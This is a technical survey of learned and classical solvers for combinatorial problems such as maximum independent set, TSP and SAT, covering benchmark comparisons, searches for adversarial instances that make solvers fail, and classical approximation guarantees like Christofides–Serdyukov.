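| RB (built to be hard), 800–1,200 nodes | 42.95 | 39.16 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 36.22 | 41.53 |
| Barabási–Albert, 1,000 nodes, 150 links per new node | 150.00 | 81.50 | 150.00 | 82.25 | – | 150.00 |
| Reddit discussions | 350.66 | 350.73 | 350.73 | 343.35 | 350.72 | 350.73 |
| Scientific collaborations | 8.70 | 8.68 | 8.69 | 8.70 | 8.75 | 8.70 |

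On the random graphs with 3,000 nodes and average degree 100, DIFUSCO's independent sets were 7% smaller than greedy's and 15% smaller than KaMIS's. DIFUSCO was trained on solutions from ReduMIS, so on new graphs of the same kind it fell far short of the quality of its training examples. A comparison of only learned solvers could have ranked these solvers without showing that some found smaller sets than greedy.

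Greedy can also fail, as it does on the Barabási–Albert graphs. These grow one node at a time, and each new node links preferentially to nodes that already have many neighbours. The 150 starting nodes have no links among themselves, so they form a large independent set, but they end up with high degrees and greedy avoids them. In a larger version with 10,000 nodes, greedy found an independent set of 67 nodes, while KaMIS found one of 1,500. In the smaller version, LwD found the full set of 150, which is strong evidence that it had learned something other than greedy's rule.

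Good methods outscored simple ones here, even though fast algorithms are suspected to be limited to about half the optimum on random graphs. One of the main proofs behind this limit assumes an average degree above $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. At an average degree of 100, KaMIS still found sets 10% larger than greedy's.

### How the solvers choose nodes

LTFT's results are close to greedy's on the larger random graphs, and Wu and colleagues examined why. On most random graphs with an average degree of at least 30, LTFT picked a node of the lowest remaining degree in more than 85% of its steps. Training on 4,000 graphs with a GPU had therefore produced a rule much like greedy's, which takes a few lines of code.

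Other solvers return the whole set at once or revise it as they go, so they have no natural order to compare. Wu and colleagues therefore constructed an order using a procedure they call serialisation. It starts from the finished set and repeatedly removes the member with the lowest degree in the remaining graph, together with its neighbours. At each step, it checks whether any node outside the set had a lower degree. If none did, the greedy algorithm could have made the same choice.

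KaMIS, iSCO and LwD rarely agreed with the greedy algorithm in the first third of this order but agreed with it very often in the rest. DIFUSCO rarely agreed with it throughout. This suggests that good solutions differ from greedy choices early and then match them, though the order is a reconstruction and doesn't show how a solver reached its set.

Local search also improved DIFUSCO's sets more than greedy's. On the graphs with 3,000 nodes and average degree 100, it added about 11 nodes to DIFUSCO's sets and only two to greedy's. Greedy's sets were still larger afterwards, averaging 185.62 nodes to DIFUSCO's 182.25.

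### How far the ranking depends on the test

iSCO came within 1% of KaMIS on most random graphs, so a GPU can be useful for this problem without any learning. On the two sets of real graphs, nearly all methods tied. Those graphs are either very sparse or small, and Wu and colleagues couldn't find enough larger, denser ones to train on. The large differences therefore come from artificial graphs, and they may say little about a user whose graphs are easy.

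Training budgets also affect the results. LwD ran out of time after 7,200 of its planned 20,000 training steps on the graphs with 3,000 nodes and average degree 100. DiffUCO, another diffusion solver, did better on these graphs, scoring 194.07, although it had trained on graphs of 1,000 nodes. Most solvers ran with their default settings.

DIFUSCO's published results are also better than those Wu and colleagues obtained. After training on 16,384 graphs, it found independent sets 8% smaller than those of KaMIS on a standard set of random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes and an average degree of about 112. In Wu and colleagues' tests, on graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 100, its sets were 17% smaller. Their smaller training set may explain part of the difference, but DIFUSCO was well behind KaMIS in both cases.

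### The same pattern in maximum cut

The maximum cut problem is to split a graph's nodes into two groups so that the number or total weight of the edges between them is as large as possible. MaxCut-Bench, introduced in *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2024), compares learned solvers with simple heuristics. One heuristic, tabu search, repeatedly moves a single node to the other group and forbids moving it back for a fixed number of steps. It beat every learned solver tested except ANYCSP, a reinforcement-learning method for general constraint problems.

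The learned solver ECO-DQN gives its network seven facts about each node. Tabu search relies on two of these, the gain from moving the node and the time since it last moved. Nath and Kuhnle kept only these two and replaced the network with linear regression. On unweighted random graphs with 800 nodes, the simplified solver reached 99.6% of the best known value, compared with 99.7% for ECO-DQN and 99.9% for tabu search.

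Another network, S2V-DQN, did improve on the heuristic it was built on. It chooses nodes one by one, as a simple greedy rule does, and on weighted grid-like graphs it raised the result from 83.8% to 96.0%. A different greedy rule, which can reverse its choices, beat S2V-DQN on several other kinds of graph, but that rule was run from 50 random starts and S2V-DQN was run only once.

### Learned solvers that beat KaMIS

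By 2026 some learned solvers were finding larger independent sets than KaMIS on the standard random graphs with 700 to 800 nodes. TRM4CO, the solver in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, applies one small network repeatedly and runs many copies in parallel with random noise. With 200 copies, its average set had 45.04 nodes, compared with 44.87 for KaMIS, but it took 373 seconds per graph on a GPU, while KaMIS took 24 seconds on a CPU. With ten copies, it took 19 seconds and its average set had 44.37 nodes.

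TRM4CO also improved on its training examples, which were initially solutions that KaMIS had found in up to ten seconds each. It found a larger set for about 16% of the training graphs and replaced the KaMIS solution each time.

However, KaMIS is no longer the strongest baseline on these graphs. RLSA, a sampling method without learning, found 45.05 nodes in 0.65 seconds on the same GPU, so TRM4CO took more than 500 times as long to reach the same quality. The best result, 45.27 in 4.5 seconds, came from combining RLSA with COExpander, a learned solver that found only 42.56 on its own. The comparison doesn't show what RLSA alone would have found in 4.5 seconds.

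TRM4CO looks better on the graphs derived from logical formulas, where it matched KaMIS in 2.2 seconds per graph, while KaMIS took 4.5 seconds on a CPU. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (2026), which learns specialised solver programs from experience, reports mixed results against KaMIS. On one family of graphs, its program found optimal sets in 7.2 milliseconds, about five times faster than either version of KaMIS.

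Matching KaMIS doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal set either. In *SailSearch*, Verma, Sarpatwar and colleagues (2026) worked with two language-model agents to design graphs whose optimum they know in advance. Each graph encodes a system of equations. Each equation has four possible solutions, represented by a cluster of four mutually connected nodes. An independent set can contain at most one node per cluster, and it can include a node from every cluster only if those nodes represent a solution to the whole system. None of the 154 eight-hour runs, which covered 13 configurations of classical solvers including both versions of KaMIS, reached the optimum. On the largest graph, with 3,996 nodes, the best set had 984 nodes and the optimum was 999. A program that recognises the equations in the graph found an optimal set in less than 0.08 seconds.

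## Searching for instances on which a solver fails

KaMIS does well on random graphs, yet it missed the optimum on every graph that Verma and colleagues designed to be difficult. A program can look for such instances automatically. It edits an instance, runs the solver on the result and keeps the edits that make the solver do worse. An adversarial instance is any valid instance that a person or program has searched for or constructed so that a given solver does badly on it. The search tries to solve

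$$\max_{x' \in G(x)} \ \ell\big(f(x'),\, y'\big)$$

where $f$ is the solver, $x$ is the starting instance and $G(x)$ is the set of instances that the search may reach from it. The loss $\ell$ compares the solver's answer on the edited instance $x'$ with the correct answer $y'$. It can be an optimality gap, an error on a yes-or-no question or, for an exact solver, the running time. If $G(x)$ contained every instance of a given size and the search always found the maximum, the result would be the worst case. Real searches cover a small part of that set and may miss the worst instance even there.

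### Keeping the correct answer known

Suppose a search program moves one city and the solver's tour becomes 10% longer. The optimal tour may also have become 10% longer, in which case the solver is no worse than before. Checking this requires the new optimum, and the search may try thousands of candidate instances. Solving each of them exactly would take far too long unless they are small.

A single change can make a satisfiable logical formula unsatisfiable, so Geisler and colleagues allow only edits whose effect on the answer they can prove. These edits don't have to be small, because even a heavily edited formula is still well-formed and has a known answer. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually make only tiny changes to the pixels and hope that the correct label stays the same, since an image with too many altered pixels becomes unrecognisable.

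A literal is a variable or its negation. These edits keep the answer to a formula the same:

- In a satisfiable formula, the program may add or delete literals as long as every clause keeps one that a known satisfying assignment makes true.
- In an unsatisfiable formula, it may delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because each deletion removes a way to satisfy a clause.
- It may also add clauses to an unsatisfiable formula, because further conditions cannot resolve a contradiction.

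Take the formula

$$(x \text{ or } y) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } x \text{ or } z) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } y \text{ or not } z)$$

Setting $x$ and $z$ to true and $y$ to false satisfies the formula, because $x$ satisfies the first clause, $z$ the second and "not $y$" the third. The program may delete the other three literals, which leaves ($x$) and ($z$) and (not $y$), and the same assignment still satisfies the result. The original formula also had a second solution, with only $y$ true, which the deletions remove.

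The program must not delete both $y$ from the first clause and "not $y$" from the third. That would leave ($x$) and (not $x$ or $z$) and (not $z$), which is unsatisfiable because $x$ forces $z$ to be true. If the program started from this unsatisfiable formula, it could delete "not $x$" or add any clause, and the formula would stay unsatisfiable.

For the TSP, Geisler and colleagues add cities. Write $d(A,B)$ for the distance between two cities. Visiting a new city $Z$ on the way from $A$ to $B$ adds a detour of

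$$d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B)$$

Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the optimal tour, and the detour through $Z$ is smaller between them than between any other two cities. Then the new optimal tour is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$:

1. If the old optimal tour has length $L$, this insertion gives a tour of length $L$ plus the detour between $P$ and $Q$.
2. In any other tour of the new map, $Z$ lies between some cities $R$ and $S$. Removing $Z$ leaves a tour of the old cities, which has length at least $L$. The tour with $Z$ was therefore at least $L$ plus the detour between $R$ and $S$.
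3. No detour is smaller than the one between $P$ and $Q$, so no tour is shorter than the one in step 1.

If $P$ is at (0, 0), $Q$ at (2, 0) and $Z$ at (1, 0.1), the detour is only 0.01. The condition holds unless $Z$ also lies almost exactly between two other cities. The program can add several cities in turn if it checks the condition against those already added. Solving the original map once therefore gives the optimal tour of every map the search visits.

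### Attacks on three networks

When the solver is a neural network, the search can calculate the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the loss. To attack a TSP network, the search moves the added cities in that direction and pushes back any city that breaks the condition. An edit to a formula is either made or not, so the search gives each possible edit a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers. It then uses them as probabilities to draw 20 edited formulas, and keeps the one on which the solver does worst.

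Geisler and colleagues first attacked NeuroSAT, which they had trained on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The attack could change 5% of the literals or, in unsatisfiable formulas, add 25% more clauses. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 39.4%, which is worse than guessing. Random edits of the same size reduced it only to 78.6%.

The search reduced accuracy mostly on satisfiable formulas. A single step cut accuracy on these from 79% to 26%, and changing 0.2% of the literals brought it below half. Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas led to a wrong answer in about 30% of cases. The difference may arise because NeuroSAT predicts "satisfiable" only when its internal computation has found a satisfying assignment, and an unsatisfiable formula has none.

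Random edits rarely cause failures this bad. With 5% of the literals changed, a random search needed 9,532 attempts on average to match the attack's loss on a satisfiable formula, even with a limit of 20,000 attempts.

NeuroSAT failed on edited formulas that the exact solver Glucose decided almost instantly. Deleting literals from unsatisfiable formulas cut Glucose's time from 0.19 to 0.03 milliseconds. Edited satisfiable formulas took it about as long as the originals.

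The attack on DTSP, a network that predicts whether a map has a tour no longer than a given length, inserted at most five cities into maps of 20 to 40 cities. When such a tour existed, the network usually gave the wrong answer. ConvTSP, which scores edges and then constructs a tour, did better. Adding five cities to 20-city maps raised its average gap to just over 2%, about the same as a simple insertion heuristic's gap on unedited maps. The search maximised ConvTSP's error in scoring edges because gradients could not be calculated through the step that constructs the tour. A search that maximised the gap directly might find maps on which ConvTSP does worse.

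### Training on the failures

Adversarial training extends the training data with the instances that an attack finds. Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for ten more rounds with 5% of the formulas edited. For comparison, they trained another copy on 10% more ordinary data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test formulas | Standard training | More ordinary data | Adversarial training |
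|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unedited | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| 50–100 variables, unedited | 81.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| 100–300 variables, unedited | 64.4 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| SATLIB, a public library | 66.1 | 66.2 | 63.7 |

Adversarial training helped more than extra data on every set except SATLIB, where the results varied widely between runs. But the gains on attacked formulas were only four to five percentage points, so the network still failed on about half of them. Stronger edits made training worse, and the researchers had to limit the changes in satisfiable formulas to 1% of the literals.

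In image recognition, making a network more robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Geisler and colleagues prove that the two aims don't conflict in principle for learned solvers, because every edited formula has a definite correct answer and a perfect solver would get all of them right. But a real network of fixed size may still face the trade-off between kinds of instance that Thyssens and colleagues describe.

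### Attacks without a known optimum

Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, found a way to do without the optimum. Their method, ROCO, makes only edits that cannot raise the optimal cost. If the solver's cost rises anyway, its solution must be further from the optimum than before. Let $c$ and $c^*$ be the solver's cost and the optimal cost before the edits, and $\tilde c$ and $\tilde c^*$ the same costs afterwards. Then

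$$\tilde c^* \le c^* \ \text{ and } \ \tilde c > c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tilde c - \tilde c^* \ \ge\ \tilde c - c^* \ >\ c - c^*$$

In the asymmetric TSP, each ROCO edit halves the distance from one city to another, so no tour gets longer. ROCO shortens only trips that the solver's latest tour doesn't use, so that tour's length doesn't change. If the solver then returns a longer tour, it has missed the one it found one edit earlier.

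ROCO needs only the solver's output, so it also works on hand-written and commercial solvers. It can use several search methods. The strongest in most tests was a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the edits. The table shows how much this attack raised the average tour cost. MatNet is a neural solver, and the other three are heuristics.

| Solver | 20 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|
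| Nearest neighbour | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Furthest insertion | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| MatNet | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| LKH-3 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The attack did more damage than these figures show, because the optimal tour probably also became shorter. MatNet withstood the attack better than the simple heuristics but worse than LKH-3. At 100 cities, a version of MatNet trained on 10,000 fixed instances had a rise of 2.2%, slightly worse than the version trained on new instances throughout.

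Another test involved scheduling computing jobs, some of which had to wait for others to finish. ROCO deleted some of these waiting rules, which gave the scheduler more freedom, but a heuristic called Tetris then took 14% longer to finish 50 jobs.

Lu and colleagues also attacked general-purpose exact solvers on maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a limited number of sets to maximise the total weight of the elements they cover. ROCO added elements to sets that the solver had not chosen. With half a second per instance, the open-source solver CBC then covered 30% less weight than before, while the commercial solver Gurobi covered about 1% less. The paper's claim that Gurobi can lose over 20% therefore seems to come from its other coverage task, which has an additional constraint. The solvers had very little time in both tasks, so these losses show how quickly they find good solutions,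 not how good their final answers would be.

### Solvers for several objectives

Some routing problems have more than one objective, such as low cost and early delivery. A solver for such a problem returns a set of compromises. A common score for the set is its hypervolume, which is larger when the compromises are better and cover a wider range. Many neural solvers solve the problem repeatedly, each time with different weights on the objectives, such as 70% for cost and 30% for time.

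Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, attack the network separately for each list of weights. They start from uniform maps and move the cities in small steps that raise the network's loss. On two-objective vehicle routing with 100 customers, the hypervolume of the solver CNH was 0.62% below a reference heuristic's before the attack and 3.99% below it afterwards. ROCO's edits produced a shortfall of 1.69%. The new attack had little effect on another solver, EMNH, whose shortfall rose from 4.11% to 4.32%.

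The optimal solution is not known after this attack edits a map, so the reported loss is measured against a version of LKH. If that version also does badly on the edited maps, the true loss is larger than the reported one.

The defence is a form of adversarial training. Given a list of weights, it tries several similar lists and trains the network on the one where the network currently does worst. On clustered vehicle routing maps with 100 customers, CNH went from 1.67% below the reference to 2.01% above it. It solved the whole test set in 51 seconds, while the reference took four hours. On uniform two-objective TSP maps with 200 cities, a third solver, PMOCO, improved only from 2.29% below the reference to 2.17% below.

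Liu and colleagues' tests on uniform, clustered and library maps show that the retrained networks generalise better, but do not measure whether they resist a new attack. Such resistance cannot be assumed, because NeuroSAT still failed on about half of the attacked formulas after adversarial training.

### Evolving slow instances for exact solvers

For an exact solver, the loss to maximise is its running time, so the search doesn't need the optimal solution in advance. Fravel and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in October 2026. They describe each instance as a list of numbers, which for a 20-city TSP are the 190 distances between pairs of cities. An optimiser proposes a list, the solver solves that instance, and the optimiser uses the running time to choose the next list. The optimiser uses no information about the problem or how the solver works.

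The search uses instances of a size at which a random one takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to solve. Twenty optimisers make 15,000 attempts each to find slow instances, in two separate runs, and the best two or three kinds of optimiser then get five runs of 100,000 attempts. The table compares the slowest instances from these searches with the slowest from random sampling.

| Problem | Solver | Evolved instance | Slowest random instance |
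|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 200 variables | Fastest of three solvers | 12.0 s | 0.47 s |
| TSP, 20 cities | Concorde | 7.99 s | 0.79 s |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 nodes | Concorde | 0.48 s | 0.28 s |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs on 5 machines | CP Optimizer | 238.6 s | 4.5 s |

The Hamiltonian cycle problem asks whether a graph has a round trip along its edges that visits every node exactly once. In a flow shop, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The flow-shop result is the most striking. CP Optimizer solved a typical random instance in 0.13 seconds and all 100,000 within five seconds, so random testing would have wrongly suggested that it always solves problems of this size that quickly. For Hamiltonian cycles, the search found little that random sampling had missed.

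Concorde makes some random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. An instance may be slow only because the seeds used in the search happened to lead to bad choices. Fravel and colleagues therefore ran the search with seeds 1 to 7 and tested the resulting instances with seeds 8 to 30. With the new seeds, the solving time fell from 9.97 seconds to 1.31 for one 20-city instance and from 13.5 to 7.99 for the instance in the table. The time for the flow-shop instance hardly changed, at 235.3 seconds. An attack on a neural solver that samples its tours at random would need the same check.

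Among the 58 measured TSPLIB instances with up to 300 cities, the slowest has 229 cities and took 2.24 seconds. The evolved 20-city instance took 3.6 times as long. In a separate experiment with a wider range of distances, another 20-city instance took 12.9 seconds.

A good tour of the 20-city instance in the table is easy to find. The simple 2-opt heuristic came within 1% of the optimum in 262 of 300 attempts. The instance's distances are all similar, so many tours are probably almost as short as the best one, and Concorde needs a long time to prove that none is shorter. The instance that took 12.9 seconds has much more varied distances, and 2-opt came within 1% in only 86 of 300 attempts, so Concorde can be slow for more than one reason.

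The evolved formula also took longer to solve than the hardest random formulas. A random formula at the satisfiability threshold took 0.94 seconds, about a thirteenth as long. When Fravel and colleagues also let the search vary the number of clauses, it reached 4.4 per variable, close to the threshold of 4.27. The resulting formula took longer to solve than 78% of the 498 SAT Competition formulas of similar size. All the formulas that took at least as long came from families that experts had designed to be hard.

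Fravel and colleagues suggest that every experimental paper should report the worst instance that such a search finds for its own solver. They estimate that this would take a few hundred to a few thousand processor-hours per problem. Many laboratories could run such a search, but only at small sizes, because it slows down as it finds worse instances. For a neural solver, the loss would be the optimality gap, so an exact solver would have to find the optimum of each candidate. This is easy for 20 cities on a plane, where Concorde solved even the slowest random map in less than 0.1 seconds.

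### Small maps that take Concorde days

People who understand how a solver works can do better than a blind search. Concorde gives each possible edge of the tour a number, which should be 1 if the tour uses the edge and 0 if it doesn't. It begins by allowing fractions and requiring only that the numbers at each city add up to 2. The shortest solution may then consist of several separate loops. A subtour elimination constraint rules out a closed loop within a particular group of cities. A map of 200 cities has about $2^{200}$ groups. Solvers therefore start with few or none of these constraints and add those that the current solution violates, as *Generating subtour elimination constraints for the TSP from pure integer solutions* (2015) explains. If adding constraints doesn't produce a single valid tour, Concorde splits the problem into cases, as *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial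 Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) describes.

The integrality ratio is the length of the optimal tour divided by the length of the shortest fractional solution that satisfies all subtour constraints. When the ratio is large, the fractional solution gives a weak lower bound, and Concorde needs more computation to prove that its tour is optimal. According to a well-known conjecture, the ratio never exceeds 4/3 when distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route.

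Hougardy and Zhong (2018), in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*, constructed maps on which the ratio approaches 4/3. They drew an equilateral triangle, connected its corners to its centre, and spaced cities evenly along all six lines. With about 200 cities, Concorde needed several days, more than a million times as long as on a TSPLIB map of similar size. *Lower Bounds on the Integraliy Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) describes these running times with the curve $0.480 \cdot 1.0724^n$ seconds for $n$ cities, which doubles about every ten cities. The same paper describes harder instances. With 52 cities, these took Concorde over two days, while Hougardy and Zhong's took about ten seconds.

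*TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, November 2026) shows that an instance can be hard for Concorde without having a large integrality ratio. On the paper's instances, leaving out too many subtour constraints allows a set of separate loops that is shorter than the optimal tour. The paper proves that, in the asymmetric case, the number of constraints needed grows at least in proportion to $1.618^n$, where $n$ is the number of cities. It also constructs sets of points in the plane that need exponentially many constraints. Concorde's running time grew exponentially on these instances, although the fractional solution was almost as long as the optimal tour.

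The evolved instances are not as hard as instances designed to be hard. Fravel and colleagues also ran Concorde on Hard-TSPLIB, a collection of 40 instances designed to be hard for its method. Concorde took longer than a minute on 23 of them, and the slowest of the rest took 28.7 seconds with only 20 cities. But automatic search also works for new problems, for which nobody has yet designed a hard family.

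### People and a language model looking for bad instances

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch, the method behind one of the agents in FrontierCO, but asked the language model for programs that output bad instances instead of programs that solve instances. People then simplified the best programs and tried to prove how bad the instances were.

One target was Best-Fit, a heuristic for packing items into as few bins as possible. It puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Researchers had studied its worst-case performance over all choices of item sizes when the items arrive in random order. On the worst instance known until then, it used 1.3 times the optimal number of bins on average. FunSearch found a list of 14 items with a ratio of 1.497. Researchers noticed that most of the sizes repeated and reduced the list to a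 pattern with two sizes. For any whole number $m$, the bins have capacity $m(m+1)$, and there are $m$ items of size $m+1$ and $m+1$ items of size $m$.

For $m=3$, the bins have capacity 12, and there are three items of size 4 and four of size 3. The best packing puts the 4s in one bin and the 3s in another, which fills both exactly. No mixture of 4s and 3s adds up to 12, so once a bin contains both sizes, the packing needs a third bin. Best-Fit puts the first three items in the same bin whatever their sizes. Two bins are enough only if those three items are the same size, which happens with probability 1/7. The average is therefore $3 - 1/7 \approx 2.86$ bins, or 1.43 times the optimum. As $m$ grows, a mixed bin becomes almost certain and the ratio approaches 1.5.

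An ordinary local search had already reached 1.478, so the language model improved the bound only slightly. But the local search produced 13 unrelated numbers between 0.003 and 0.540, from which nobody could have guessed a general rule. The next table gives lower bounds on the worst-case ratio for this and two other problems.

| Problem | Before | Local search | FunSearch | After human work | Known upper bound |
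|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit bin packing, random order | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Nested clusterings | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 | 16 |
| Gasoline problem | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 | None |

The clustering result is about how much worse the groups must get when each finer grouping has to fit inside the coarser ones. The gasoline problem is to place fuel canisters around a circular route so that a car can complete it with the smallest possible tank. A conjecture held that one heuristic never needs more than twice the optimal tank size, even in a version with several quantities to balance at once. The new instances disprove the conjecture for that version.

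The largest change was for the Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm, which lists every sensible compromise between weight and value for packing a knapsack. It adds one item at a time, and nobody knew of a case in which an intermediate list was more than a small constant factor longer than the final one. FunSearch found an instance with a factor of 647. The researchers used it to construct a family of instances proving that the algorithm's running time can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of its input and output.

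Nikoleit and colleagues used small language models, including GPT-4.1 nano, so current models may need less human help. The method failed on some problems. On a different kind of nested clustering, for example, it didn't rediscover the bounds people had already proved.

### What a search can establish

If a search finds an instance with a gap of 30%, the solver's worst-case gap is at least 30%. If it finds nothing above 2%, a much worse instance may still exist, because the search may have been too weak or explored the wrong instances. For example, Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, used a trained model to look for bad cases of a geometric covering problem. Their automatic search reached a ratio of 20/13, about 1.54, and running it longer didn't help. When an expert supplied a better structured starting point,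 it reached 14/9, about 1.56. The best proved upper bound is 1.93, so even worse cases may exist. Showing that a solver has no bad instances requires a proof, like those behind the approximation ratios of classical heuristics.

An instance that is hard for one solver may be easy for another. Three SAT solvers needed at least 12 seconds for the evolved formula, but a fourth, march, needed only 0.63 seconds. Fravel and colleagues also evolved a small flow-shop instance against Google's solver CP-SAT, which needed 18.2 seconds for it, while CP Optimizer needed 0.33. In principle, any single instance is easy for an algorithm that has its answer stored. Instances evolved against one solver are therefore an unfair test for comparing it with another. A fair comparison should run a separate search against each solver, with the same budget.

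A search that scores each instance by the fastest solver's time can find instances that are hard for every solver in a group. When Fravel and colleagues included march in the group, the hardest instance they found took every solver at least 1.36 seconds, more than 130 times as long as a typical random formula. The search that found the flow-shop instance in the table used only CP Optimizer, but the instance was also slow for CP-SAT, which failed to prove a schedule optimal within ten minutes.

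Some adversarial instances could never arise in the solver's intended application. The distances in the first 20-city instance are nearly all equal, which is impossible for 20 places on a flat map, so a delivery firm can ignore it. The firm has more reason to worry about Geisler and colleagues' maps, which contain a few extra customers in ordinary places.

An instance found by search doesn't show how often a solver fails, even if the instance is realistic, because the search selected it for its high loss. For example, NeuroSAT's accuracy of 39.4% under attack is not an estimate of its accuracy on formulas from circuit design. To estimate a failure rate, a firm still needs a random sample of its own instances.

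How often such instances occur matters less if someone benefits from making the solver fail. For example, a person who submits jobs to a shared scheduler could choose jobs that slow it down for everyone else. The attack by Geisler and colleagues requires the network's weights, which they point out an outsider usually doesn't know. But ROCO and the search by Fravel and colleagues only require running the solver many times, so keeping the weights secret would not prevent their use.

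## What classical analysis guarantees and what hardness theory rules out

The best-known proof of an approximation ratio for the TSP is short enough to give in full.

### A tour that is never more than 50% too long

Christofides and Serdyukov independently found the same algorithm in the 1970s for the metric TSP, where distances are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Let $L$ be the length of the optimal tour.

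1. Connect all the cities with the shortest possible network of links, the minimum spanning tree. Removing one link from the optimal tour leaves a network that still connects every city, so the tree's length is at most $L$.
2. Mark every city that has an odd number of tree links. Each link has two ends, so the numbers of links at the cities add up to an even total, and the number of marked cities must be even.
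3. Pair up the marked cities so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, which takes polynomial time. This distance is at most $L/2$. To see why, follow the optimal tour but skip the unmarked cities, which gives a round trip no longer than $L$. Its odd-numbered hops form one pairing of the marked cities and its even-numbered hops form another. The shorter of these is at most $L/2$.
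4. Add a link for each pair to the tree. Every city now has an even number of links and the network is connected, so some round trip uses each link exactly once. Follow it and skip any city already visited, which never adds length.

The tour is therefore at most $L + L/2 = \tfrac{3}{2}L$ long.

The algorithm can come arbitrarily close to this limit. In one example, 101 cities zigzag between two parallel rows, with each city 1 km from the next in the zigzag and very slightly more than 1 km from its neighbours in its own row. The spanning tree is the zigzag, with 100 links. Only the two end cities have an odd number of links, and they are about 50 km apart, so the algorithm joins them and returns a tour of about 150 km. A tour that goes out along one row and back along the other is about 101 km.

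Without the triangle inequality, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant approximation ratio for the travelling salesman problem unless P = NP. Take any graph with $n$ nodes, and set the distance between two nodes to 1 if an edge joins them and to $1{,}000n$ if not. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the optimal tour has length $n$, and otherwise every tour is longer than $1{,}000n$. A polynomial-time algorithm with ratio 1,000 would therefore decide whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists, which is NP-hard. The same argument works for any other constant.

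For more than 40 years, nobody could improve on the approximation ratio of 3/2 for the metric TSP. According to Computational Complexity, some researchers tried to prove that any improvement would imply P = NP. In 2020, Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered the ratio to $3/2 - 10^{-36}$. Their algorithm starts from the shortest fractional solution that satisfies all the subtour constraints, then draws a random spanning tree in which each edge appears with probability equal to its fraction, so the tree is on average as long as the fractional solution. Pairing up the cities that have an odd number of tree edges then adds very slightly less than half that length.

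*A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) gives the largest improvement on the 3/2 guarantee so far, just over $2 \times 10^{-30}$. For an optimal tour as long as the equator, that is an improvement of less than $10^{-22}$ metres. Klein guesses that the true limit is 4/3.

Progress has been larger for the graphic TSP, where the distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reduced the ratio from 7/5 to 89/64, or about 1.391, the first improvement in 14 years. The paper also cites the known result that achieving a ratio below 123/122 is NP-hard for the metric TSP. So nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a gap of 10%, or even 1%, on every metric instance.

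### Heuristics that rank differently on average and in the worst case

The nearest-neighbour rule sends a vehicle to the closest unvisited customer at each step. Suppose the vehicle starts at kilometre 0 on a straight road, with customers at kilometres 1, −2, 5 and −10. It visits them in that order and returns to the start, travelling 36 km, although the shortest round trip is 30 km. The first three moves each leave a customer in the opposite direction, so the vehicle has to turn back over road it has already covered.

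Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis proved a worst-case bound for this rule in 1977. Let $\ell_i$ be the length of the hop that leaves city $i$, with the cities numbered so that $\ell_1 \ge \ell_2 \ge \dots$ For any two cities $i$ and $j$, the tour reached one first and could have gone straight to the other, so the distance between them is at least the smaller of $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$.

Now shorten the optimal tour to the $2k$ cities with the longest hops. The result has $2k$ links and total length at most $L$. Each city touches two links, so its hop can be the smaller one at most twice, and therefore

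$$L \ \ge\ 2\,(\ell_{k+1} + \dots + \ell_{2k})$$

Taking $k = 1, 2, 4, \dots$ divides all the hops except $\ell_1$ into about $\log_2 n$ groups, each with a total of at most $L/2$. The longest hop is also at most $L/2$, so the whole tour is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 1)$ times the optimum. The same paper shows that the ratio can grow logarithmically by constructing instances where it exceeds $\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2(n+1) + \tfrac{4}{9}$, which is 4.8 for 8,191 cities.

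The 2-opt routine has a much worse ratio. It stops when no exchange of two edges shortens the tour. Hougardy, Zaiser and Zhong proved in 2020 that its worst-case ratio on metric instances is exactly $\sqrt{n/2}$.

On uniform random maps, the order is almost reversed. The typical figures below come from a 1997 case study by Johnson and McGeoch and measure the excess over a lower bound that is within about 1% of the optimum.

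| Heuristic | Typical excess on uniform maps | Largest possible cost divided by optimum, 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | about 25% | at most 7.5 |
| Christofides–Serdyukov | about 10% | 1.5 |
| 2-opt, from a greedy starting tour | about 5% | at most 71 |

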